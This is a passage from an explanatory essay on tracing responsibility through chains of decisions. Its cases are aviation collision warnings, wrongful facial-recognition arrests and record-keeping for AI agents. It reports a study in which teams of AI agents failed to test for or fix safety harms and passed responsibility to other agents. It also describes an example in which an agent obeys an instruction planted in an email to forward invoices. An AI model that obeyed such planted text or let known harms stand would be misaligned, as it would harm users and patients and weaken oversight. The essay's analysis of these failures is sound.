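| 34 | the Boeing's crew switch off the autopilot and begin to descend |
| 22 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | the Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
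| 0 | the aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) identifies two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction to descend even after TCAS advised them to climb. On the cockpit recording, one crew member said "it says climb" and another answered that the controller was guiding them down.

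The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, because its advisories went to the pilots and he could learn of them only if a pilot told him by radio. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after the advisories, when he could have done little. Their report was also about the aircraft that was following TCAS, not the one he had sent down into its path.

He was also working alone. The other controller on duty that night had gone to rest, which the company's management had tolerated for years when traffic was light. Controllers in the German city of Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging, understood the danger and knew whom to call. They tried to phone Zurich but could not get through, because maintenance work had shut down the main phone system there and the backup line was faulty.

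The Tupolev's crew, by contrast, received both warnings, had full authority over their aircraft and had enough time to climb (36 seconds), but they lacked a clear rule about which warning to follow. The BFU found that the international regulations, the national regulations based on them, and the manuals of the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory. This suggests a seventh condition for chains with more than one source of warnings, which is that the recipient has to know which warning takes priority.

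### What changed afterwards

The BFU argued that the design of TCAS allows only one procedure, in which the crew must follow a resolution advisory at once and then tell the controller. In a passage that the aviation news site FlightGlobal quotes, the BFU accepts that this may mean departing from the controller's instructions. It has good reasons to put TCAS ahead of the controller in this situation. TCAS has current data about both aircraft, while the controller may be busy with others, and TCAS advice works properly only if both crews follow it. A crew that checks with the controller first uses up the seconds that the advisory was meant to provide.

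In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, rewrote its rules to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it contradicts the controller's instruction. A controller who hears of one must now stop directing that aircraft until the conflict is over. Skyguide accepted criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

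The new rule did not end the problem. In June 2011 two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. Swiss investigators, whose findings Squawk7777 (2013) posted on a pilots' forum, blamed an air traffic control clearance that put the aircraft on converging paths, and a crew that followed TCAS at first and then went back to following the controller. This single incident shows only that a clear rule can still fail under pressure, since crews who follow an advisory without trouble rarely make the news.

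A warning that can block a decision has to be accurate and infrequent enough for the people it blocks to accept it. The aviation rule works partly because resolution advisories are rare and obeying one is easy, often requiring only a brief change of altitude. If the alerts on old target records had worked the same way, the Minab site would have stayed off the list until an analyst had checked it. But those alerts were common in the weeks before the war, and obeying all of them would have removed many targets from the list. Commanders would have wanted a way round the rule, and would probably have got one. In the benefits chain, a blocking warning might stop a suspension when the score is barely over the cut-off or the record is incomplete, instead of appearing on every file.

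### Teams of AI agents

AI agents can also fail to pass on problems, and researchers can rerun the agents' work under different rules, which nobody can do with an air strike. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model, across five of Anthropic's Claude models.

In the main task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of $1,000 or less per patient. The researchers chose goals that no program could meet together. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and catching 27 of them would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the program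 treated no one unnecessarily. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

Either a single agent did the whole job or a team of nine agents shared it. In the team, a manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder, and the coders could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, and 5 or less with the other two models.

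A second task, building a news recommender, reversed the order. The most popular articles were mostly false, so the agents had to trade off views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the same model behaves alone, or from how a team of that model behaved on another task.

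Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data or to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents passed responsibility to another agent, explained the harm away or simply carried on. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in social psychology that people are slower to help in an emergency when others are present.

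They then checked whether these behaviours could explain the difference in safety. Averaged over the models, the single agent's catch rate was 24 percentage points higher than the team's. When they controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix, the difference shrank to 4 points. The link between these behaviours and safety was weaker on the recommender task, where it held consistently for only one model. The analysis also depends on the model that read the transcripts. That model had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its judgement, although it had to support each finding with a quotation.

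The agents' narrow focus was partly justified. Developers train them to follow instructions closely, and a coder that rewrote its colleagues' work whenever it had a doubt could also cause harm. Each coder did roughly what the manager had asked. The team had a safety goal for the whole program, but no coder had the job of making sure the finished program met it.

The researchers tried several remedies, and some of the most obvious ones did little. One rule required any coder with a safety concern to take it to the manager, who would decide what to do. In another version, they told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Neither reliably closed the gap, nor did having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with the two most capable models.

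It worked better for the manager to make one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any file. On average, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, though the effect varied across models. The most reliable remedy combined this safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone, which raised the share by 32 points.

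The contrast between the escalation rule and the safety lead is probably the most useful result for other chains. An escalation rule takes effect only after someone notices a problem, and coders who tested only their own parts often had nothing to report. The safety lead was responsible for looking for problems and had the power to fix them, so it didn't have to alert anyone else.

The evidence is limited because all the models came from one company and the researchers treat the single agent's choice between lives and cost as the right one. A team with a safety lead treated more patients and spent more money, which a hospital might or might not want.

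The remedy is also harder to apply across organisations. The safety lead could change any file because all nine agents worked in one shared folder. Nobody in the benefits chain has access to the fraud model, the cut-off and the workflow rule together, and three suppliers are unlikely to give an outsider that access. The agency could still appoint an official to run invented claimants through the whole chain, hear doubts from caseworkers and suppliers, and halt suspensions while someone investigates those doubts. The official couldn't repair the model, but the caseworker who noticed the claimants with two jobs would know whom to tell.

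## Why can investigators often not find where a recommendation came from?

Suppose the agency appoints such an official, and the caseworker tells her about the three honest claimants with two jobs. The official then has to work backwards from the suspensions to the scores. This reconstruction means establishing after the event who did what, with what information and under what authority. It works only if each step left a record and somebody can match one firm's records with the next firm's.

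Police use of facial recognition shows how hard it can be to find where a recommendation came from. Lawyers and reporters have had to trace several wrongful arrests back to their source. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database and picks out the most similar faces, so it can return a lookalike even if the person in the photograph isn't in the database.

### From West Fargo to a jail in Tennessee

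Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating several bank frauds in and around the city, and detectives from the separate force in neighbouring West Fargo were working on a similar case. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, the West Fargo detectives ran pictures from fake identity cards through facial recognition software from Clearview AI, which has a database of billions of photographs taken from the internet. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman for crimes* quotes West Fargo police as saying that Clearview found a potential suspect "with similar features to Angela Lipps", a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. That wording doesn't make clear whether the software or an officer first attached her name to the face.

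West Fargo's detectives never had enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. They shared the result with Fargo at Fargo's request, and Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had searched the surveillance photographs as well as the fake card. Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief, later pointed out that the face on a fake card might not belong to the person using it. So even a correct match might have identified only someone whose picture a fraudster had used.

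The Fargo officer in charge then compared the suspect with Lipps's social media accounts and her driving licence photograph. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* suggests that the officer had no other evidence. Fargo police told CNN that they had also taken steps "independent of AI", but it is unclear what those steps were. Clearview makes the agencies that use it acknowledge that its results are "indicative and not definitive" and need further research. Fargo police received the result second-hand, so they had presumably never agreed to that condition.

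Prosecutors decided that the evidence was enough to charge Lipps, and on 1 July 2025 a judge signed a warrant valid nationwide. US marshals arrested her at home on 14 July. It is unclear from the press accounts whether the judge knew which picture West Fargo had searched, but Fargo's own detectives were wrong about this, so it is hard to see how the judge could have known.

Lipps spent more than three months in a Tennessee jail. Her lawyers have seen a 14 July email to several North Dakota officials about her arrest, but Tennessee did not tell the sheriff's office in Cass County, where Fargo is, that it had her extradition waiver until October. Fargo police say they can't determine whether she was held so long because of a probation violation or because she fought extradition. Once she reached North Dakota, the jail there had no easy way to tell Zibolski's officers that someone wanted on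 their warrant had arrived.

Her lawyer eventually obtained bank records, which showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee when the frauds took place. Prosecutors passed this on to the Fargo detective on 12 December, and the jail released her on Christmas Eve. By then she had been in custody for more than five months, and she later lost her house and car because of unpaid bills. The dismissal allows prosecutors to bring the charges again.

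Fargo police had trouble reconstructing their own case. When the story became public in 2026, they first said they had used the right safeguards. A few days later, at least six months after the judge signed the warrant, Zibolski found out which picture West Fargo had searched and admitted mistakes. He said that nobody "at the executive level" had known that West Fargo had bought the software, and that he would not have allowed its use. His detectives evidently knew, since West Fargo says they asked for the result, but nobody senior enough to set rules for using it did.

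Zibolski has since banned his force from using other forces' facial recognition, saying "we don't know how it's run or how it's overseen". Fargo also sent the surveillance photographs to a state intelligence centre with trained staff, which identified other potential suspects.

### A name from an email list

The source was known in Lipps's case, but the public account of an earlier case does not identify the person who ran the search. Yu and Wessler work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Kimberlee Williams, a woman in Oklahoma. They describe how she came to spend six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

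In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. An investigator at the bank took a picture of the suspect from security footage and sent it to Crimedex, an email list for police and private investigators across the country. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph. The bank's investigator then passed this on to the police in each county.

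| Who received the name | What they learnt about its source |
|---|---|
| The bank's investigator | someone on the email list had found a match |
| Montgomery County police | software had identified her, but not whose software or who had used it |
| Police in the other two counties | she was "recognized", and was a suspect in Montgomery County |
| The court | she had been identified, and a detective had confirmed it by comparing photographs |

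The last row comes from Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology*, which summarizes the ACLU's account. The story comes entirely from Williams's side, and neither article includes a reply from the police.

The word "recognized" made a software result sound like an eyewitness's judgement, and the warrant application added a detective's confirmation. A judge or defence lawyer reading the application would have had no reason to ask about an algorithm, which company made it, or how good the picture was. Police in the other two counties also seemed to have two reasons to suspect her, the recognition and the Montgomery County investigation, but both came from the same search.

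Nobody checked where Williams had been, though her location-tagged social media posts would have placed her in Oklahoma. One of the frauds involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected with the customers' accounts, and the detectives didn't look into that either.

Williams is the fourteenth person publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States because police relied on a false match, though ten of the others on the ACLU's list were arrested after her. Police detained her in June 2021, but the ACLU didn't publish her story until April 2026. The delay could have several causes, but cases are harder to find when the warrant conceals the use of the software. The true number of such arrests is therefore probably higher than 14, by an unknown amount.

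### "Investigative leads, not evidence"

Police forces generally accept that a match proves nothing on its own. Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the national police database for Britain's police chiefs, describes matches as "investigative leads, not evidence", and says officers must make further checks before they act. On this view an incomplete record of the search matters less, because the evidence for an arrest has to be strong enough without the match. Detectives also follow up anonymous tips.

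That argument is fair when the later evidence is independent of the match, such as fingerprints or bank records. It fails when the only later evidence is that the two faces look alike, because the software chose the person for looking like the suspect. A detective who compares the photographs repeats the software's test by a less suitable method, with a strong hint that they match.

Facial recognition software can also influence a witness's identification. If the software picks a lookalike and the other people in the photo lineup look less like the person police are seeking, a witness will tend to choose the lookalike. The ACLU counts at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such lineups. Robert Williams sued Detroit's police with the ACLU's help after officers wrongly arrested him in January 2020. Under the 2024 settlement, Detroit officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based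 only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup.

The Detroit rule can work only if the warrant application reveals that software produced the suspect. A Detroit judge who received an application like the one in Maryland, which left out the software, could not tell that the rule applied. The rule also concerns lineups, whereas the Maryland police relied on their own comparison. Kimberlee Williams wants Maryland to bar arrests based on a match followed by any human identification, and to stop police from relying on searches by outsiders.

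### Searches in England and Wales

British police run most of their facial recognition searches on a single national system, which should make the searches easier to trace. An officer submits a picture, such as a security camera image, and software compares it with photographs of people who have been in police custody. According to POST, Parliament's research office, the system lists the most similar images, and an operator checks the matches and passes them to the investigating officer.

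His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects the police in England and Wales, reported on police facial recognition searches in November 2026. In *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS accepts that the technology can be a valuable tool, including for identifying missing or dead people, but it found inconsistent oversight and safeguards. Some less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a match. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors' finding that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took "inappropriate investigative action".

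UK police forces make more than 300,000 requests a year for retrospective facial recognition searches. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, inspectors found that record-keeping varied and that forces often had too little information to judge what the searches contributed to investigations. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that wants tighter limits on the technology, puts the finding more strongly, saying that forces are not recording how they use the searches, so people could become suspects "without a documented reason". On either account, some suspects would struggle to find out how their names came up.

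Police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. LBC reports that, of the 43 forces in England and Wales, two had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the national database, and 22 had sent incomplete returns or none. A 1% audit wouldn't find many mistakes anyway, and it can't include searches that nobody recorded. If a force made 5,000 searches a year and ten of them led officers to the wrong person, a random 1% would have about a one in ten chance of including any of the ten.

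Inspectors found the limits of these records when they looked at bias. In 2024 the National Physical Laboratory found that at the system's usual threshold, the similarity score needed for a match, the algorithm returned more false matches for some demographic groups. Police chiefs raised the threshold, which reduced both false and successful matches. Forces learnt of the change in November 2024, and later that month the chiefs lowered the threshold again after officers complained. An investigator would need to know the score and the threshold on the day of the search to tell whether someone arrested that autumn came under suspicion because of the setting.

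Before the inspection, the Home Office reported that the police were "confident" that their training and practices protected the public from the bias. The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, but given the state of the records, this is weak evidence that it had not.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, might have asked about the bias, but it did not know of it until about a year after the police had changed the threshold. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said that her office had learnt of the bias only the week before. She called this "disappointing", given her office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

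The ICO has also audited five police forces as part of work on facial recognition that it began in 2025. The ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that the forces had generally documented their legal basis for using the technology. But a force can do this without recording its searches. Greater Manchester Police had no policy for searching the national database and had not defined who was responsible for doing so, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. The ICO recommended that all forces log their use comprehensively.

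### Records that exist but don't help

In the two American cases, the result travelled informally, through an email list and a request from one group of detectives to another. Such channels are quick, and they suit fraud investigations because fraudsters move between towns and states. But nobody using them has to record what they did or answer questions about it later. Formal channels can also fail, even when every participant keeps records.

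One common reason is that the records don't share a case number. In the benefits chain, the agency files a suspension under the claimant's name, while the supplier may have recorded the same person only as one of thousands of requests that arrived overnight. If the platform firm keeps no link between the two, the official with the complaint about second jobs can't tell the supplier which scores to look at. A shared reference might also have helped in Fargo. A note linking the search to the picture West Fargo had used would have shown the detectives that the surveillance photographs were missing.

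Records may also be deleted before anyone knows they are needed. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams about 17 months after the last withdrawal. If the person on the email list had run the search early on and deleted the log after a year, it would have been gone before Williams knew she needed it. Lipps was lucky that banks keep records of small purchases for reasons unrelated to criminal investigations.

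Forces can't keep everything for ever, because the law often requires deletion. The British inspectors criticised forces for keeping custody photographs that they should have deleted and that searches could still find. Computer Weekly cites estimates that the national database unlawfully holds between hundreds of thousands and several million images. Forces may therefore be keeping innocent people's photographs too long while not keeping records of searches long enough. Deletion also changes the database, so running an old search again may produce a different list.

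Rerunning a model can also mislead investigators if the model has changed. Suppose the claimant with a score of 0.62 appeals after the supplier has moved from version 3.1 to 3.2, and the agency asks the supplier to check. An engineer enters the old record, gets 0.58 and reports that the model does not classify the claimant as high risk. That is true of version 3.2, but the suspension was based on a score from version 3.1. Unless somebody saved the original score or the version number, the agency might conclude that its own staff had made a mistake.

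Commercial secrecy can keep a good record from the people who need it. In the nH Predict case, for example, the court has let UnitedHealth withhold the program's code and data. Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping these from competitors, but a judge or regulator could examine them in confidence.

### Dead ends inside one platform

Investigators can lose track of where a recommendation came from even when one company runs the whole system. X, the social network, has voluntarily published much of the code that chooses posts for its users' timelines, first in 2023 and again in a large update in 2025. In November, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far an outsider could follow that code. They started from the finished timeline and worked backwards through about 615,000 lines, checking at each point that the live system used the part they were reading.

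They found 13 places where the running code depends on something that X did not publish. In one, the code reduces the weight of posts from accounts that a user doesn't follow. The published factor is 0.75, but X can override it in the live system, so a reader can't tell how much weight these posts lose. In another, the code attaches labels from Grok, X's language model, to each post, but the release contains neither the instructions Grok receives nor the model itself. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

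The release also contains code from 2023 that the current system no longer uses. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to settings in it that would have looked like further dead ends to anyone who didn't check whether the code still ran. An investigator could waste a lot of time on them, or draw conclusions from rules that no longer apply.

The audit shows what outsiders can trace, and X's engineers may be able to fill in many of the gaps. It also describes the system in general, so it can't explain why one person saw a particular post on a particular evening. Even X would need the scores and settings from that evening to explain that.

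### Whose idea was it?

AI agents complicate the search further because they act on text from many sources using a person's permissions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, distinguish two trails that an investigator might need. One shows how authority passed from the user to the organisation running the agent, then to the agent and any agents it enlists. The other shows where the information came from.

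Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy her inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to forward her invoices to an outside address. If the agent obeys, tracing who authorized the action leads to the user, who gave the agent access to her email. Only tracing the information leads to the sender. Similarly, in the Lipps case, the authority for her arrest was well documented, with charges from a prosecutor and a warrant from a judge, but the detectives were mistaken about where their information came from.

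Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to trace every consequential action by an agent to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. After reviewing 89 sources from 2023 to 2026, they conclude that few documented deployments reliably allow all of this from end to end. Undocumented deployments may be better or worse, though an organisation that had solved the problem would have little reason to hide it.

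## What must be recorded to show who decided and on what basis?

The official looking into the claimants with two jobs would have an easier task if every firm in the benefits chain had recorded eight facts at the time of each hand-off: what came in, what went out, which version of the software ran, its settings, what the step did to the information, when it ran, who or what ran it, and on whose authority. With these, she wouldn't need the fraud model's code. For the claimant who scored 0.62, the entries might look like this (the details are invented).

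| | Fraud model | Case platform | Workflow tool | First caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | claimant's record on 3 March | 0.62 | "high risk" | "suspend payment" |
| Output | 0.62 | "high risk" | "suspend payment" | "agree" |
| Version | model 3.1 | label rules 7 | action rules 2 | screen layout 4 |
| Settings | two decimal places | cut-off of 0.60 | one agreement is enough | none |
| Transformation | estimated a risk from the record | replaced the score with a label | matched the label to an action | approved without change |
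| Time | 3 March, 02:10 | 3 March, 02:15 | 3 March, 06:00 | 3 March, 10:41 |
| Identity | supplier's scoring service | platform firm's labelling service | workflow firm's task service | staff number 4417 |
| Authority | contract with the platform firm | contract with the agency | agency's instruction to propose suspensions | her power to suspend payments |

The same case number must appear in all four columns so that their entries can be matched. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposed framework for AI that coordinates clinical care, lists such identifiers first in its decision record, along with the version of the treatment pathway. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for a separate entry at every hand-off between agents.

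Each row records something the official needs and can't get from the others. Without the input, she can't tell a bad model from a good one that received a bad record. Fargo's detectives had a similar problem when they didn't know which picture West Fargo had searched. Without the original output, she can't tell a score of 0.62 from one of 0.97. She needs the version to repeat the calculation, and the settings to know whether the score was over the threshold that day, because people can change the threshold, as British police chiefs did for facial recognition. Without the transformation, she would find a number in one firm's files and two words in another's, and would have to guess how they were connected. The time shows whether the caseworker agreed before or after the payment stopped. If the identity isn't recorded, she has nobody to question, as with the unknown person on the email list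 in the Maryland case. If the authority isn't recorded, she can see that the workflow tool proposed a suspension but not whether the agency had ever authorized it to.

Where a person takes part, the record needs four more facts.

| Field | First caseworker's entry | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| What she saw | the claimant's name and "suspend payment" | whether she could have known that the case was borderline |
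| Options offered | one button, "agree" | whether she chose between alternatives |
| Edits | none | whether a condition in the decision came from her or from a rule |
| Reason | blank | what, if anything, she weighed |

TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an audit trail from a decision trail. An audit trail shows who did what and when. A decision trail also shows the evidence available, what the software did with it, what the reviewer saw, and what she accepted, changed or escalated. The agency's log in the benefits case, which records two clicks, is an audit trail.

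Disagreement must be recorded too. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a decision record that keeps dissenting views next to the final recommendation, and an auditor who checks that the approval came before the action. In the benefits chain, one agreement is enough. If the second caseworker had thought the suspension was wrong and left the task alone, the log would show a single "agree" and no record of her disagreement.

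### Following the data in both directions

The table starts on the night of 3 March, but somebody chose the cut-off of 0.60 long before that. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes a kind of record that covers both that night's events and the earlier choice. Provenance is a record of where information came from and what happened to it, and scientists often use it to make their results reproducible. Decision provenance applies the same methods to accountability. It records the inputs to a decision, the decision itself and its later effects, as well as the decisions people made when they designed the system.

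Records also need to show everyone an error affected, which is easy to neglect. Suppose the official confirms that model 3.1 mistakes a second employer for undeclared income. She can correct one claimant's case by tracing that suspension back to the model. To find the others, she has to trace forward from the model to every score it gave someone with two jobs, and then to the labels and stopped payments that followed. If the records only let her trace backward, the agency will restore payments only to people who complain.

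Singh and colleagues also want systems to use these records while they run. A program could refuse expired data, or stop a model from scoring data from a different source than its training data. In the benefits chain, the platform could hold back its labels whenever a score came from a different model version than the one someone had chosen the cut-off for. That check needs only a version number and would have caught the switch from 3.1 to 3.2 on the first night.

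There are two ways to capture this information. In "disclosed" provenance, programmers write into each application what it should record, so the records include the details they care about but omit anything they didn't think of. In "observed" provenance, the operating system or cloud platform records the data flows of every application that runs on it. This misses little, but the records are enormous, hard to read, and limited to that one environment. Observed provenance at the supplier would show that a few bytes left for the platform firm's server at 02:10, though perhaps not that they were a fraud score. Singh and colleagues expect most chains to need both, plus some manual entries.

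The paper offers a proposal but no implementation to test it. It makes the modest claim that the records would mostly show an investigator which component and which organisation to examine more closely.

### A common vocabulary

Records from four firms are hard to join if each firm describes its work in its own way. *PROV-DM* (2013), published by the web standards consortium W3C, offers a shared vocabulary with three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

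In these terms, the claimant's record, the score, the label and the proposed action are entities. The scoring run is an activity that used the record and generated the score, and the supplier is the agent associated with it. The labelling run then used the score and generated the label, and the chain continues to the caseworker, an agent who acted on behalf of the agency. Anyone who understands the standard can trace the suspension back to the claimant's record, whichever firm wrote each part.

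One distinction that matters is between using something and deriving something from it. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint and never applies it, so the activity used the paint but the painting doesn't derive from it. Likewise, a scoring run might load the claimant's whole file, including her nationality, without nationality affecting the score. The standard doesn't specify when a derivation exists, so a bare statement that the score derives from her earnings and not her nationality is only as reliable as the person who wrote it.

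An agent can also rely on a plan, a set of steps for reaching some goal, such as the rule "0.60 or more is high risk". A plan is itself an entity, so its author, date and source can be recorded too. A trail that begins with one claimant's suspension can then lead back to the meeting where someone chose 0.60.

PROV can also record where the provenance record itself came from. The record keeper can group a set of statements into a "bundle" and attribute the bundle to whoever made it. If the supplier's records give a score of 0.62 and the platform firm's give 0.82 for the same case, the two bundles show which firm recorded which figure, but not which figure is right.

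PROV does not divide responsibility. In its example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for the head of a department, who acts for a university. All four are responsible in some way, but the standard does not specify which of them bears responsibility "and to what degree". That limit is sensible for a record format, and dividing responsibility once the record is complete is a separate problem.

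### Following a request

Software engineers already use distributed tracing to follow activity across many systems. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit for this, records each unit of work as a "span" with a name, a start and end time, and an identifier. Every span also carries the identifier of its parent, the span that led to it, and an identifier for the whole trace. When one service calls another, it passes these identifiers along. As OpenTelemetry describes it, a trace might begin when someone presses a button on a website and include every service that helped to respond. W3C's *Trace Context* sets a standard format for passing the identifiers, so that tools from different vendors can read them.

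If the three software firms in the benefits chain adopted this, the official would get much of what her case number is meant to provide without further work. She could see that a call to the fraud model led to a call to the platform, and when.

But a trace follows a computation, and a decision about a claimant may not fit inside a single trace. The overnight run could score 10,000 claimants in one trace, and the caseworker's click, eight and a half hours after the score, would normally start another. A trace also needn't contain the score, the cut-off or the text on the caseworker's screen. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) therefore proposes that records of AI agents follow a decision instead of a request, and link the prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls, policy checks and grants of authority that led to an action.

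### Six actions and two instructions

Grants of authority are the hardest of these to recover later. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) proved that ordinary logs and traces, even complete and accurate ones, cannot in general show under whose authority an agent acted. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent, which may cover many separate pieces of work. Both work at Splunk, which sells log-search software.

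Their example has one agent with two delegations at the same time. The log contains six actions in two traces.

| Action | What the agent did | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | read a file in Drive | A |
| 2 | read from Slack | B |
| 3 | read another file in Drive | A |
| 4 | read from Confluence | B |
| 5 | posted to Slack | B |
| 6 | wrote a file in Drive | A |

The log does not show which actions belong to which delegation. Mishra and Sharad give two answers that fit it. One assigns trace A to the first delegation and trace B to the second, and the other assigns everything in Drive to the first and everything else to the second. These are the same answer, because the actions in trace A are exactly the ones in Drive. But a different answer also fits the log. The agent could have read a file, looked at Slack and posted a summary there for the first delegation (actions 1, 2 and 5), and done the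 other three for the second. There are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 ways to divide six actions between two delegations so that each gets at least one, and the log is consistent with all of them.

More generally, let *E* be the events, *C* the causal links between them, *A* their attributes (such as the user, tool and time), and *R* the assignment of events to delegations. An ordinary log records *E*, *C* and *A*. Any log with at least two events allows two different assignments, *R* and *R′*. Since the log doesn't record either assignment and no attribute encodes them, both are consistent with the same *E*, *C* and *A*. So no method can determine the true assignment from the log alone.

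The proof is short and nearly restates its assumption that the log leaves authority out. It rules out only certainty. File names and timing will often make one assignment far more plausible than the other 61, and investigators routinely rely on such inferences. These inferences become less reliable when two delegations overlap and look alike. Suppose the benefits agency gives the workflow tool a standing instruction to propose suspensions for "high risk" claimants, and a temporary one in March to propose them for anyone who has changed address. Both result in a caseworker seeing "suspend payment" at 06:00. If a tribunal later finds the temporary instruction unlawful, the agency has to work out whose money to restore, and the log can't settle this for a "high risk" claimant who had also changed address.

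From this Mishra and Sharad derive four requirements for a record.

1. Every event carries a lasting identifier for the delegation it belongs to.
2. The record keeps authority separate from cause and effect, because one delegation can cover many traces and one trace can involve several delegations.
3. When an agent passes part of its job to another agent, the new delegation points back to the old one, so that a search for the first also finds everything done under its descendants.
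4. All the systems describe actions and their targets in common terms. The paper's minimum is four verbs: read, write, share and invoke.

A session or task number isn't enough to show who delegated an action. An agent that fails and tries again may start a new session, a second agent will have its own session, and a plain number doesn't identify a parent session or task. Agents also shouldn't fill in a "delegation ID" field themselves. A trusted party has to issue the identifier and tie it to a person or service whose identity the system has checked. Mishra and Sharad assign this job to a gateway between the agent and its tools. If an action arrives with no delegation, the gateway marks it "unknown", so that a gap in the records isn't mistaken for an action that nobody delegated. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly rejects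 records that name only the party that acted, and adds the specific policy clauses behind each decision.

Mishra and Sharad also simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents to test the usual methods. Grouping events by trace recovered 6% of a typical delegation's events when agents read from several tools in parallel, and 4% when they often retried failed steps. Typical delegations in those two workflows had broken into 35 and 55 unconnected pieces. In the third workflow, where agents enlisted other agents, each delegation happened to form a single connected trace, and the same method recovered everything. Grouping by time recovered all of a typical delegation's events in every workflow, but a wide enough window will always do that, because the measure does not penalize including other people's events. The broad pattern is more reliable than any single figure, because the paper's text and results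 table are inconsistent about which method produced some of the figures.

The paper's own method gets a perfect score by construction, since the gateway records the answer in advance. It covers only actions that pass through the gateway, so an agent that reaches its tools another way leaves no entry. In tests on a small system, the method added only 247 bytes per event and under 0.3 milliseconds of delay for 95% of calls.

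The official needs a record of provenance as well as authority. In the case of the email that told an agent to forward invoices, a perfect record of delegation would lead her only to the user, and she would need provenance to find the sender.

### When is a record good enough?

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and derive five conditions a record must meet to support it.

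| Condition | The auditor's question | How the benefits chain falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | the log has the clicks but not the score |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | no entry shows retries, delays or a caseworker who held back |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | no entry shows what the caseworker saw |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | the agency's trail ends at the two caseworkers |
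| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | each firm can edit its own files |

They give each condition a measure. For the first condition, they separate the share of relevant actions that appear in the record from the share of necessary fields that are kept for each action. Suppose the agency obtains logs of all five actions in the benefits case (the score, the label, the proposal and two clicks), but each entry holds only an output, a time and an identity. The share of actions recorded is 5 out of 5. However, each of the three software entries has only 3 of its 8 necessary fields and each click has 3 of 12, so the average share of fields kept is 32.5%. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that it logs every action, even though the official couldn't reconstruct any of them from the logs.

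The measures yield a pass or fail only after someone sets thresholds, and Nian and colleagues offer no guidance on what those should be.

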